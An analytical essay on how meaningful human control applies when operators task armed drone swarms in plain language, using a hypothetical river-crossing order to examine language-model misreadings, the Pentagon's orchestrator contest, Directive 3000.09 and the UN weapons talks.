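# Meaningful human control when operators command weapons by conversation

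## How operators give orders to weapons in plain language

Conversational tasking means giving a machine its mission in ordinary spoken or written language, with the machine able to answer. Drivers already set routes this way. Developers in the United States and Russia are now building similar systems for groups of drones, some of them armed, so that one person can state what should happen and leave the details to software. The Pentagon calls this software an "orchestrator". It turns the operator's words into a plan, and the plan into commands for several vehicles at once.

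An uncrewed vehicle is an aircraft, boat, submarine or ground vehicle with nobody on board. A person may steer it by remote control, or software may do most of the steering. A loitering munition is a small uncrewed aircraft with a warhead. It circles over an area until a person or a program picks a target, then dives and destroys itself in the explosion, so soldiers also call it a kamikaze drone. An autonomous weapon is one that, once a person has switched it on, can select and attack a target with no further human action. The same aircraft may or may not count as one, depending on its software and its orders. For example, a loitering munition is autonomous if it is sent to search a valley and attack anything shaped like a tank, but not if a soldier aims it at one particular tank.

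A language model, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, is a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. This training also makes it good at rewriting, so it can turn a loosely worded sentence into a list of instructions in a fixed format, which makes conversational tasking possible.

Two more terms come from research on people who work with machines. Situation awareness is a person's grasp of what is around them, what it means and what will probably happen next. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's recommendations, or its lack of warnings, instead of checking for oneself. An operator who assumes all is well because the screen shows no warning shows automation bias just as much as one who accepts a bad suggestion. The two are connected here because someone directing a dozen drones beyond the horizon gets most of their situation awareness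 from the same software they are supposed to check.

### One order, from the microphone to the drones

An operator with twelve armed drones might say at dusk, "Keep armoured vehicles from crossing the river tonight, and stay away from the village." This is a goal-level order, which states a desired result and limits but does not name the targets. Products differ, so the sequence below combines what American and Russian developers describe.

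The system first uses speech recognition to convert the operator's voice into the most probable string of words. Engines, gunfire and strain in the voice make this harder, and Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm ‘orchestrator’* described voice control as probably the biggest challenge in the American project. If noise drowns out everything after the comma, the remaining words still form a grammatical order, but one that doesn't mention the village. The operator can catch the omission if the system displays a transcript or gives a readback, which means repeating the order in full, and can then correct it with one more sentence. But troops want voice control because in combat their hands are on a weapon and their eyes are scanning for danger, which also makes it hard for them to check a transcript.

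A language model then turns the text into a structured task with a goal, a place, a period and some limits, but much of this information is missing from the sentence. "Keep from crossing" could mean firing warning shots, wrecking the crossing or destroying the vehicles. "Stay away from the village" could forbid flying over it, firing into it, or setting off any explosion close enough to hurt someone there. "Tonight" could end at midnight or at sunrise. Together, these readings allow eighteen different missions. It is also unclear whether an armoured ambulance counts as an armoured vehicle.

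A machine has to act on one of the eighteen readings. In *Team Players*, an article on spoken control of uncrewed vessels, Strachan warns that language models "tend to fill in gaps and make assumptions", so small differences in phrasing could materially change the meaning. Strachan recommends that any authority a commander delegates be explicit, limited and reversible, and never inferred by the software. To show the operator which reading the model has produced, the system can either ask a clarifying question before acting, when the order has more than one plausible reading, or restate the task in its own words and wait for a correction. If it does neither, the reading becomes part of the plan without the operator being told.

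In the planning stage, the software assigns jobs to the twelve drones. Suppose the river has two bridges and a ford. The planner might put two drones over each, keep six on the ground with full batteries to relieve them, and mark a no-go area extending 500 metres around the village. If one bridge is 400 metres from the nearest house, the two halves of the order conflict, and the software must either leave that bridge unwatched or shrink the no-go area. The original order didn't reveal this conflict. The operator can settle it if the software shows the plan on a map with the conflict marked, but won't know about it if the software only says "plan ready, three crossings covered".

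The system then issues a confirmation prompt, which asks the operator to approve an action the system has already prepared. The operator can accept, amend or refuse. How much control this gives the operator depends on what the approval covers. Strachan's article opens with a fictional scene in which a watch officer sends three underwater vehicles to inspect an intruder, looks at the picture they send back, and only then orders a strike with a personal authorisation code. That order covers one specific contact, which the officer has seen and identified. In the river case, an approval given at dusk could cover an attack at three in the morning on vehicles that were nowhere in sight when the operator gave it, unless the system prompts the operator again.

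After approval, software converts the plan into commands that set each vehicle's route, height, sensor settings and conditions for releasing a weapon. Few operators will read these commands. According to AI Spectrum India's summary of the American requirements, an orchestrator should put orders into a universal command format, choose actions from "playbooks" for each type of vehicle and keep thorough logs. An investigator can later use a log to find where the village was dropped from the order, but the log doesn't help the operator during the mission.

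Finally, the drones send back data, which the software turns into sentences such as "Two armoured vehicles approaching the ford from the east." The operator can ask for more information, change the order or cancel it, as long as the radio link holds and the weapon can still turn away. Operators get most of what they know about the fight from these reports. This is also the stage where they can most easily mistake a program's classification for a fact, because "armoured vehicles" sounds the same in a synthetic voice whether the sensor had a clear view or picked up only a few warm pixels.

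### The American contest

On 13 January 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon's office for dealing with commercial technology firms, opened the Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator prize challenge with the US Navy and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), which is part of Special Operations Command. The challenge offers up to $100 million for software that turns a commander's intent, given by voice, text or touch, into action by a whole fleet of machines (Defense Innovation Unit, *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge*, 2026).

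The motive for plain-language control is largely a shortage of people. Ukrainian units assign one operator to each drone, and Defense One's *The Pentagon leans into drone swarms with a $100M challenge* describes American commanders who cannot spare the troops to do the same. Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who directs the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, gave a second reason in the launch notice. He said orchestrators should let people "work the way they already command", using plain language to express effects, constraints, timing and priorities instead of clicking through menus or programming behaviours.

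Donovan is right that menus are slow and need training. But plain language works between soldiers partly because of what goes unsaid. A lieutenant who hears "stay away from the village" may have driven through it that morning, knows why the captain cares, and will have to answer for getting it wrong. A menu has a box for the stand-off distance and can block the order until the operator fills it in, whereas a spoken sentence can leave the distance out. Donovan seems aware of this difficulty, adding in the same statement that the human, as "the ethical decision maker", must always keep a clear understanding of what the system is doing and why. That requires far more than speaking instead of clicking, and plain language does not automatically provide it.

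The orders that officials give as examples vary widely in how much they leave open. Breaking Defense quotes "place crafts 1-5 in echelon left", which leaves almost nothing to interpretation. Another example is an order to hold position and save battery "unless a threat crosses Line Bravo", which requires the software to judge what a threat is. Strachan cites a third, "Shadow that vessel at twenty kilometers and avoid radar exposure." According to NextGenDefense, the product must be software only, run on existing military vehicles and keep the fleet within limits that the human operator sets. It must also work through patchy communications. Breaking Defense reports that the software should also adapt its plan to new information without stopping to ask the human for instructions. A commander under fire would understandably want this, but it conflicts with asking a clarifying question, which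 is the simplest safeguard for the river order.

The organisers planned five phases over six months, beginning with software alone and moving on to real vehicles. NDTV's *Anthropic Made Pitch In Drone Swarm Contest During Pentagon Feud*, a syndicated Bloomberg story, quotes the Pentagon describing the later stages as "target-related awareness and sharing" and eventually "launch to termination". The contest therefore progresses from moving vehicles to carrying out attacks, and a company that joins for the early work has to decide what it thinks of the later stages.

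### Is translation a small job?

The companies' roles differ in scope. OpenAI is a partner in two of the bids that the Pentagon selected, one of them led by the autonomous-vehicle maker Applied Intuition. Two anonymous people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that OpenAI's technology would only translate commanders' spoken words into digital instructions, and would not be used to operate the swarm, integrate weapons or handle targeting (*OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial*, 2026). Bloomberg's reporters also reviewed the submission led by Applied Intuition, which places OpenAI's technology in "mission control", where it would help translate voice commands. By contrast, SpaceX and its subsidiary xAI are reportedly working on the entire project, according to The Decoder's *Musk's companies join Pentagon competition for voice-controlled autonomous drone swarms*.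 The same article reports that several defence officials worry about generative AI in weapons and want to confine it to translating commands.

Google withdrew from the Pentagon's drone swarm contest on 11 February, even though its proposal was among the successful ones. Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026) cites internal records showing that the decision followed an ethics review. Google's official reason was a lack of "resourcing", and a spokesperson later said the company was focusing on projects where its models are most effective. Google continued to work with the military, and in April it agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose", according to Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal but exits $100 million drone swarm*.

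Anthropic also applied, and the Pentagon turned it down. The company proposed using Claude to translate a commander's intent and coordinate the fleet, but not to make targeting or weapons decisions autonomously. A person familiar with the bid told Bloomberg that Anthropic saw no conflict between the bid and its refusal to support fully autonomous weapons, because a human could still monitor the system and stop it.

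The limits set by OpenAI, Anthropic and the officials all rest on the idea that translating an order is separate from deciding whom to attack. Whether it is depends on the order. UAS Vision's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest* gives "left" as an example of a spoken command that the software would convert, and converting "left" is clerical work. Converting the river order means choosing one of eighteen missions, only some of which destroy vehicles with people inside. A company could fairly answer that other software assigns the targets and that the operator approves the plan. That answer is sound when the plan shows the chosen reading plainly enough for a tired person to notice if it is wrong. Otherwise, "translation only" describes the model's place in the software but gives little indication of how much its translation determines.

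The winner is not yet publicly known. Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026) reports that on 19 November 2026, ten months into a contest meant to take six, the department announced that it had advanced the programme and would publish the results when the programme was complete. The announcement quotes a Navy SEAL on the programme's staff as saying that the software "places the operator at the center of autonomous operations", but it includes no figures on how often any entrant's software misread an order.

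### What developers have shown, and what they have only announced

Some of this technology has already flown outside the contest. In West Texas, the defence company Anduril had a single technician direct four drones with voice and keyboard commands while a reporter for Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Sneak Peek* watched. The drones took off, joined formation and flew a patrol, and one broke away to fire a simulated missile at an imaginary attacker. The US Army's Joint Understanding and Dialogue Interface, which Strachan describes, was an earlier, partial step. It was an attempt at two-way conversation between soldiers and robots, using statistical classifiers to infer what a speaker intended.

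Primordial Labs of New Haven, Connecticut, is the company that has committed most to speech. Its product, Anura, lets a user task uncrewed systems by talking instead of using a controller or a screen. Primordial says it has field-tested voice-operated drones for Army special operators. It has also flown them for reporters from Breaking Defense and other outlets, so the technology has been demonstrated, though by the company that sells it.

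Anura's move into tanks is so far only an agreement. On 7 October 2026, Primordial Labs (2026) announced a "master teaming agreement" with General Dynamics Land Systems, under a headline about bringing natural language control to ground combat vehicles. *GDLS and Primordial Labs partner on natural language vehicle control* (Singsit, 2026) describes the deal more cautiously, as an agreement to explore the technology. *Cześć Abrams, rozwal wrogi czołg* (Łysoń, 2026) lists the possible vehicles as the M1 Abrams tank, the Stryker troop carrier and the future XM30 infantry fighting vehicle. A crew member's spoken order could switch on sensors or send a drone on a task, according to *Abrams dostanie głos. Załoga będzie wydawać rozkazy dronom* (Spider's Web, 2026). *If I could talk to the Main Battle Tank* (Szondy, 2026) notes that the software runs offline, which matters when an enemy is jamming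 the crew's radio.

On the same day in St Petersburg, the Russian research and production centre Ushkuynik presented a system for controlling groups of ground and air drones at a national drone congress. Миронов (2026) describes how it works in *В России создали систему управления роем дронов с помощью голоса*, a short item for the state news site Vesti. The operator speaks or types a command into an application. The software recognises the command, determines whether the drones can carry out the task and divides it among several of them. The operator then confirms the start. A representative of the centre said the command is checked before it goes to the drones, but did not explain whether a person or a program checks it. Миронов writes that the system gives a human full control of the mission, but offers no trial results to support that.

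The most worrying case is Swarm Forge, a Pentagon experiment on 8 January 2026 in which one lead drone and three kamikaze drones struck three simulated tanks within seconds. It did not involve speech, as far as published accounts show. The narrator of the official video says that "the leader drone will identify what needs to be hit". But Auterion, the contractor whose software coordinated the swarm, told Breaking Defense that a single human operator had designated the targets and left the details to the AI. Perhaps both accounts are true, if the operator marked the tanks and the lead drone then found them again. Still, they differ on whether the operator or the lead drone decided what to strike, and a viewer can't tell from the video which is right.

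Adding conversation to such a system would give its operator much more to hear and say: a readback, perhaps a question to answer, a plan to approve, a report every few minutes and a word for stopping. Each of these would feel like being in charge, but which of them would give the operator control over the use of force?

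## What meaningful human control requires

Meaningful human control is the standard that a person, not only a machine, must actually decide on the use of force and be able to direct it. Campaigners, diplomats and philosophers have argued about it since 2013, and several similar phrases now compete with it. These phrases are easy to confuse but require different things of an operator, so a drone system with an "approve" button might meet one standard and fail another.

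### From a slogan to a list of requirements

Article 36, a British campaign group, brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into use in April 2013 with a paper on UK policy. Ministers had promised that British weapons would always operate under human control. Article 36 replied that this could mean almost anything, since a programmer who writes targeting software years before a war exercises human control of a sort, and so does a soldier who switches a machine on and walks away. The group therefore asked for *meaningful* control over each attack.

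Heather Roff, a political scientist, and Richard Moyes of Article 36 developed the idea in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons*, a 2016 briefing paper for UN delegates. They started from two cases they expected nearly everyone to reject. In one, a machine uses force with no human control. In the other, a person presses a fire button whenever a computer gives the cue, without clear awareness of what is going on. If the second case is unacceptable, control requires more than having a person press the button. Roff and Moyes proposed that the technology be predictable, reliable and transparent, and that its user have accurate information about the weapon, the surroundings and the result sought. They also proposed that a person act, and be able to intervene, in time, and that someone be accountable afterwards.

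A requirement for human control over "each attack" depends on how much one attack can include. If everything twelve drones do along a river between dusk and dawn counts as one attack, a single approval at dusk would meet the requirement. Defining a specific attack as a use of force against an identified target or group of targets, at a known place and time, avoids this problem.

Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre set a lower bar in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, a 2015 primer for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. They required that operators make informed, conscious decisions about using weapons, that they have enough information to know the action is lawful, and that designers, testers and trainers have done enough for the operator's control to be effective. They did not require that operators be able to recall the weapon. They looked first at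 how people control existing weapons, and nobody can recall a shell or many kinds of homing missile. Requiring recall would therefore mean that much of modern warfare lacks meaningful human control.

This is a good argument against making recall an absolute requirement, but a much weaker one for ignoring recall, because a shell lands within a minute or two, while a loitering drone may wait for hours.

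Daniele Amoroso, an international lawyer, and Guglielmo Tamburrini, a philosopher of robotics, dealt with this by letting the requirement vary. Their *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* (2021) gives the human three jobs: to keep a malfunction from causing a massacre, to be someone a court can hold responsible, and to ensure that a moral agent makes life-and-death decisions. It then uses a scale by the roboticist Noel Sharkey to set how much control each kind of weapon needs. At the top level, a person deliberates about a target before starting any attack. At the second, a program suggests targets and a person chooses among them. At the third, the program picks a target and a person must approve it. At the fourth, the program picks a target and a person has a short time to veto it. At the bottom, the program attacks with no human involvement.

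Amoroso and Tamburrini made the top two levels the default and allowed lower ones only as internationally agreed exceptions, such as defences against incoming missiles. On this scale, a drone system that proposes a target and waits for a spoken "yes" is in the middle, below their default. Changing the prompt to "engaging in ten seconds unless you object" lowers it another level, although the operator hears nearly the same sentence.

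### Tracking and tracing

In their 2018 paper, *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, the Delft University of Technology philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven adapt John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility. In that theory, an agent controls an action if the action comes from a mechanism that responds to reasons and is the agent's own. For example, a person who would have put a knife down on seeing a child controls the knife in a way that a sleepwalker doesn't. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the theory to systems made of people and machines, and propose two conditions for meaningful human control.

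The tracking condition requires the whole system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. A single good outcome can't show that a system meets this condition, because the condition also concerns what the system would do if the facts were different. In the river order, the operator presumably added "stay away from the village" because people live there. Suppose the software sets a no-go area extending 500 metres from the village, and the villagers, frightened by the shooting, move to a barn 700 metres away. A drone that then strikes a vehicle beside the barn has followed the order as the software interpreted it, but it has not tracked the reason for the order, because its behaviour didn't change when the people moved.

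Testers could check for tracking by changing the facts and seeing whether the system's behaviour changes too. They could replace a troop carrier with an armoured ambulance, turn the column around, or fill the barn. But this takes many tests. If a system makes no mistakes on 100 independent simulated nights, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 per cent (at 95 per cent confidence), and this estimate holds only if real nights resemble the simulated ones.

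It is also unclear whose reasons count. The operator may want the bridge held whatever the losses, and the brigade commander may want it intact for next week, while the law protects the people in the barn regardless of what either wants. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven included designers and deployers and spoke of *relevant* reasons, which allows the law to count but doesn't settle a conflict between the operator and the commander.

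The tracing condition requires that the outcome lead back to at least one person, somewhere in the chain of design and use, who understands what the system can do and what effects it may have. The same person must recognise that others could rightly blame them for those effects. This is harder to satisfy when the chain includes a language model, because the necessary understanding may be split between people. An engineer may know how the model tends to misread orders but know nothing about the river, while the operator knows the river but does not know that the model sometimes drops a clause.

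This account doesn't require anyone to approve an attack, so a well-designed system could satisfy both conditions with no person involved at the moment of firing. A system could also fail both conditions even if a person approved every shot, which makes the account a useful check on the belief that adding a human makes a weapon controlled. But it is too permissive as a complete standard for weapons, at least for anyone who agrees with Amoroso and Tamburrini that a person should decide whom to kill.

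### The American standard: judgment instead of control

The United States government avoids the word "control". Its policy is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. The central rule is that designers must let the people who command and use a weapon exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The department issued the first version in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*.

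Judgment and control do not always go together. A commander may judge well and then release a weapon that nobody can influence afterwards, while an operator may have full control of a drone without knowing what is under it. The American phrase covers judgment but does not specify how long a person must keep control of the weapon. It is also a design rule, so a system can meet it by allowing judgment that a tired operator never exercises, although the directive separately requires training and "appropriate care" from the people who use the system.

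Just Security's July 2026 article *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* notes that "appropriate" human judgment has no formal or agreed definition. American diplomats told the UN in 2016 that this was intentional, because the right level of judgment depends on the circumstances. They have a point, since a ship's crew with eight seconds to stop a missile can't deliberate the way someone planning a bombing can. But without a definition, outsiders can rarely show that a given system falls short.

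The directive sets three more definite requirements that matter for spoken orders. Testing must give enough confidence that a weapon will complete its engagements within a timeframe, area and other limits consistent with what the commander and operator intended. A weapon that can't do so must stop or get further input from the operator before continuing. The interface must be "readily understandable to trained operators", report the system's status and provide clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The directive gives as an example an interface that makes clear which actions the operator has to perform and which the system will perform.

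The clause on stopping or asking comes close to requiring conversation, but it helps only when the machine can tell that it is about to leave the intended limits. If the operator meant "tonight" to end at midnight and the software stored sunrise as the end time, a drone that attacks at three in the morning detects no breach of its limits, so nothing prompts it to ask.

The directive also classifies weapons by who selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon selects its own targets, even if an operator can override it. A particular formation of enemy tanks is a specific target group, but a model of tank or a general class such as "armoured vehicles" is not. So if the twelve drones may attack whatever armoured vehicles turn up, they are an autonomous weapon system under American policy,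 even if they converse with the operator. Just Security describes a harder case, in which a commander sends a swarm against a formation that scatters before the swarm arrives. The directive doesn't settle whether the swarm may then hunt the tanks one by one.

The directive doesn't ban autonomous weapons. Three senior officials must approve most of them before formal development and again before fielding. Some defensive systems and some non-lethal ones are exempt, and the deputy secretary can waive the review when there is an urgent military need. The directive also doesn't require a human "in the loop", which usually means that a weapon can't fire until a person approves the target. If it did, it wouldn't need a procedure for approving weapons that select their own targets. In June 2026, however, a defence official told NOTUS for *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that under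 the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop".

The directive also covers only weapon systems, and an orchestrator, which carries no explosives, may not count as one. The House Armed Services Committee's defence bill for 2027 would have the Pentagon extend the directive to mission planning. An analyst quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* called this a "big change". *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), goes further and argues for treating the software that selects targets and decides when to strike as a weapon system in its own right. That seems right for an orchestrator. If its interpretation of an order determines which vehicles the drones destroy, a review of the drones alone would not examine how those targets were chosen.

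### The revision that President Trump ordered

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which required the Secretary of War (the defence secretary) to issue an updated directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. No updated version was publicly known by early December. The department may have finished one without releasing it, but the January 2023 version remains the latest public one.

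The memorandum hints at what a new version might contain. It calls for AI that is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. The White House defines steerability as the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour so that it pursues given objectives, and controllability as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed". Both properties are useful in an orchestrator, but a swarm could have both and still choose every target itself. The memorandum does not mention human judgment over the use of force.

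Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary a week later, worried about a revision that would speed up fielding, compress testing or limit commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgment. Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 update as a Pentagon official, is less worried. He told NOTUS that he trusts the military to want reliable weapons, but he would like Congress to write into law the central role of humans in decisions to use force.

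The Senate Armed Services Committee has tried to do something like that in its draft defence bill, finished on 10 June. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the bill would require human supervision, a way to intervene or terminate, a fail-safe that enables manual control, adequate monitoring data, and records of the data and logic behind each choice of target. These requirements are far more concrete than "appropriate levels", but they cover the conditions in which a person could exercise judgment and do not describe the judgment itself, a gap that NOTUS also points out. The House version was less specific, and Liang thought it uncertain whether the Senate text would get through Congress.

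### The UN talks

Diplomats have discussed the same problem for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts particular weapons through separate protocols. Its Group of Governmental Experts has been drafting text on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS). The group prefers the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which combines the two rival words.

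*CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), the draft from the CCW GGE on LAWS, refers to human judgement and control just after a paragraph that permits the use of these weapons only in accordance with international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war. That law requires attackers to distinguish civilians from military targets, to avoid civilian harm out of proportion to the military advantage, and to take precautions. The draft therefore treats human judgement and control as a means of obeying existing law. Article 36 also saw it as something owed to people in its own right.

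At the start of 2026 some participants complained that agreed language on predictability, traceability and reliability was missing from the draft, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*, a newsletter by disarmament campaigners. The language was back by the summer. ICRC (2026), a working paper by the International Committee of the Red Cross on the July draft, discusses one paragraph that called for predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability, and another that prohibited LAWS whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires. Paragraph 36 required human judgement and control and listed four practical measures for meeting that requirement. In March *Box V* (2026), by the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots, had welcomed a line in the text under which nobody can transfer responsibility to a machine.

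The July paragraphs show what states were considering, but it would be a mistake to quote them as agreed, because the document list kept by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, shows another revision on 3 September. The group adopted its final report by consensus the next day, as its chair later told delegates in a session transcribed by the United Nations. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, calls the adopted report "heavily watered-down". References to human judgement and control evidently survived, since Türkiye put its interpretation of them on record. According to a United Nations transcript, Türkiye considers that they create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control of a weapon at every phase of its use.

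The treaty's members then met in Geneva for their Seventh Review Conference, which ended on 21 November 2026 without the mandate to negotiate a treaty that a majority had wanted. By Løvold's account of the last night, the draft at about two in the morning was a mandate to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia objected to "negotiate" and reportedly also to "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions was gone. Jurist reports that the expert group now has 2027 and 2028 to elaborate an instrument, and that states will decide only at the end whether it will be binding. The conference's Swiss president called this a significant step forward. The Red Cross regretted the result and repeated its call for binding rules that preserve meaningful human control.

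Consensus gives every member a veto, so Russia or the United States can block a binding text in 2028 as well. Companies building conversational control in the meantime will have no treaty definition to follow.

### Five conditions for control

The standards disagree about how much control is enough, but they draw on the same few ingredients. Five conditions cover them:

1. Knowledge: the operator knows enough about the situation, the weapon and its likely effects to judge the attack.
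2. Intent: the system pursues what the operator meant, including the limits.
3. Decision: a person decides on the specific attack.
4. Intervention: that person can change or stop the attack in time.
5. Responsibility: an investigator can trace what happened to a person who understood the system and had authority over its use.

The table shows which standards include which conditions. "Partly" means that a standard covers some of the condition or supports it indirectly.

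| Standard | Knowledge | Intent | Decision | Intervention | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roff and Moyes | Yes | Partly | Yes, for each attack | Yes | Yes |
| Horowitz and Scharre | Yes | Partly | Yes, on using the weapon | No | Partly |
| Amoroso and Tamburrini | Yes | Partly | Yes, with exceptions | Yes | Yes |
| Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven | Partly | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Directive 3000.09 | Yes | Yes | Only for semi-autonomous weapons | Partly | Yes |
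| Senate committee draft | Yes | Partly | Left open | Yes | Yes |

The UN phrase is hard to place in such a table, because "context-appropriate" leaves the amount of control to each state's reading.

Nearly everyone wants an informed operator and someone to answer for the result. The main dispute is over decision and intervention, the two conditions that are hardest to meet in a fight because they need a working radio link and a person with time to spare. Developers' assurances tend to cover only one or two conditions. Anthropic's argument that a human could monitor the swarm and stop it concerns intervention. OpenAI's reported restriction to translating commands concerns intent, because translation can preserve or lose the operator's meaning. Both assurances could be accurate without anyone having decided on the attack at the ford.

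### Two hard cases

Suppose the system reports two armoured vehicles at the ford and asks for approval. The operator, who has been awake for twenty hours, presses "approve" without opening the camera image. The operator could have intervened by refusing, and the log records who pressed the button. Roff and Moyes would still deny that this is control, because they started from almost exactly this case, and Horowitz and Scharre would agree that the decision was neither informed nor fully conscious.

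On Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account, tracking and tracing are both satisfied if the drones would have held fire for an ambulance and the officer who planned the mission understood the system and accepted responsibility for it. The attack might then be under meaningful human control through the designers and that officer, with the operator's button press adding nothing. Under Directive 3000.09, the design may be acceptable because it allowed the operator to exercise judgment, and the fault would lie in how the operator used the system.

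The case shows that the decision condition is empty without knowledge. None of the standards specifies a number for how much knowledge is enough. A reasonable minimum is that the operator could state what the weapon will hit and why, and could name something that would make the attack wrong. An operator who has heard only "two armoured vehicles" can't do this. Even a conscientious operator can fail to meet the knowledge condition by approving a strike based on a false label. NOTUS reports that American forces mistakenly struck a girls' school in Iran early in the 2026 war, after reportedly outdated data had labelled it a military facility.

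Suppose an operator fully understands a strike but cannot intervene after ordering it. The camera shows a troop carrier full of soldiers at the ford. The operator studies it, checks the surroundings and orders the strike, but then jamming cuts the link, and no one can stop the drone during its thirty-second dive. Anyone who fires an artillery shell is in roughly the same position. A vehicle moving at 36 kilometres per hour covers 300 metres in that time, so an ambulance could drive into the blast, but most of what the operator saw is still true when the drone hits. Horowitz and Scharre would count this as control. Roff and Moyes wanted a capacity for timely intervention, and could reply that the time to intervene was just before the dive.

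The verdict changes if the link is lost at nine in the evening, just after the operator approved the plan. The operator knew the situation well at nine, but by three in the morning that knowledge is six hours old, 720 times the length of the dive, and the vehicles at the ford may still have been at their base when the operator gave approval. If a video feed still reached the operator but no commands could be sent back, the operator could watch an ambulance approach and know precisely what was about to happen. The knowledge condition would be fully satisfied, even though the operator had no control over the outcome.

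The ability to intervene therefore matters more when the person decides earlier. An operator who approves an identified target seconds before impact needs little power to call the weapon back, but one who approved a plan at dusk needs a lot. Some American writers would still accept the early approval, because they argue for "meaningful human command" or for judgment spread over a weapon's life, from design to use. For the river order, the question is whether approval at nine can count as a decision to attack at three, given that nobody had seen the vehicles when the operator approved.

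## Orders that state a goal and leave the targets open

When an operator approves a plan at nine in the evening and drones attack at three in the morning, the operator has made a decision, but whether it was a decision about that attack depends on how much of the attack the order specified. "Destroy that vehicle" specifies nearly all of it. "Keep armoured vehicles from crossing the river tonight, and stay away from the village" specifies the purpose and leaves most of the rest to software. A log would record both orders under the operator's name.

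### A ladder of orders

The table sets out four orders, from the narrowest to the widest.

| Order | What the operator has decided | What the software still chooses |
|---|---|---|
| "Destroy this vehicle" | Which vehicle to destroy, and that force is justified | The route and the moment of the dive |
| "Destroy these three vehicles" | Which three to destroy, and that force is justified | Also which drone takes which vehicle, and in what order |
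| "Destroy any tank in this square for one hour" | The kind of target, the place and the period | Also what counts as a tank, and which vehicles to hit |
| "Keep armoured vehicles from crossing the river tonight, and stay away from the village" | The result, and a limit of unstated size | Also whether to use force at all, and where |

Under the order "these three vehicles", the software makes choices that don't affect who gets hit. Three drones can be paired with three vehicles in six ways, and all six destroy the same three vehicles. Under "any tank in this square", the software's choices determine which crews die, and possibly whether the people killed are soldiers. This is the biggest step on the ladder, and only the two narrower orders identify a specific attack.

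The order to "keep them from crossing" the river doesn't specify whether to destroy anything. The operator who gives it may have had warning shots in mind, whereas one who says "destroy any tank" has at least decided to destroy tanks.

A narrow order can also widen without anyone noticing. If the marked vehicle drives behind trees and a similar one comes out, the drone's software has to determine whether it is the same vehicle. The drone stays on the target the operator chose only if the software identifies it correctly.

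Armed forces already use or test systems at several of these levels. *Auterion's Nemyx software capable of supporting hundreds of UAVs in swarm* (Rozouvan) describes a military exercise in which an operator marks four vehicles and the drones then engage them independently. Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb in June 2025 was closer to the "any tank" order. Scientific American's *How Drone Swarms Work* reports that planners chose the airfields, while the drones' software had learned from images of long-range bombers and struck when the camera view matched. In June 2026, American, British and Australian soldiers sent drones to a location in the English countryside, where the software divided up the sector and picked out targets in the woods (Australian Department of Defence, 2026). Picking out a target is still a step short of attacking it, and an American military official told Defense One (2025)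 that autonomous targeting and firing was "not protocol right now" but that the military would eventually have to reach that point.

### Where Swarm Forge belongs

The Pentagon's Swarm Forge demonstration of 8 January 2026 is hard to place on the ladder because accounts of it differ. The contractor says the operator designated the targets, which would make the order equivalent to "destroy these three vehicles". In the official narration, the lead drone identified them, which would make the order closer to "any tank in this square".

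Most of the published detail supports the contractor. Auterion (2026) says that the operator assigned objectives and authorised lethal effects, while software handled navigation, formation flying and the final approach. MEXC's *Pentagon’s Mass-Drone Test Signals Near-Term Deployment*, a repost of a Forbes article by David Hambling, says that the operator clicks on each of three targets and the drones do the rest. If the swarm loses a drone, another takes over its target, so the operator still chooses the targets. But this account relies heavily on interviews with Auterion's chief executive, and the company benefits from looking both advanced and safe. The military has disclosed less. In DefenseScoop's *U.S. military says it conducted the first kinetic drone swarm* (2026), a defence official says that a single operator commanded the drones, but does not specify whether or how they used AI.

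A small change to the test, in which drones flew at a column of inflatable tanks, would have shown which of the two accounts was correct. Suppose soldiers had replaced the second tank with an inflatable ambulance after the operator's clicks. Drones that went where the operator clicked would have hit the ambulance. A lead drone that identified targets itself might have avoided it, but might also have moved on to a fourth tank that nobody had selected. Leaving identification to the machine can therefore prevent one kind of mistake while allowing another. A log of each click's time and position, alongside each point of impact, would show which kind of system the Pentagon tested.

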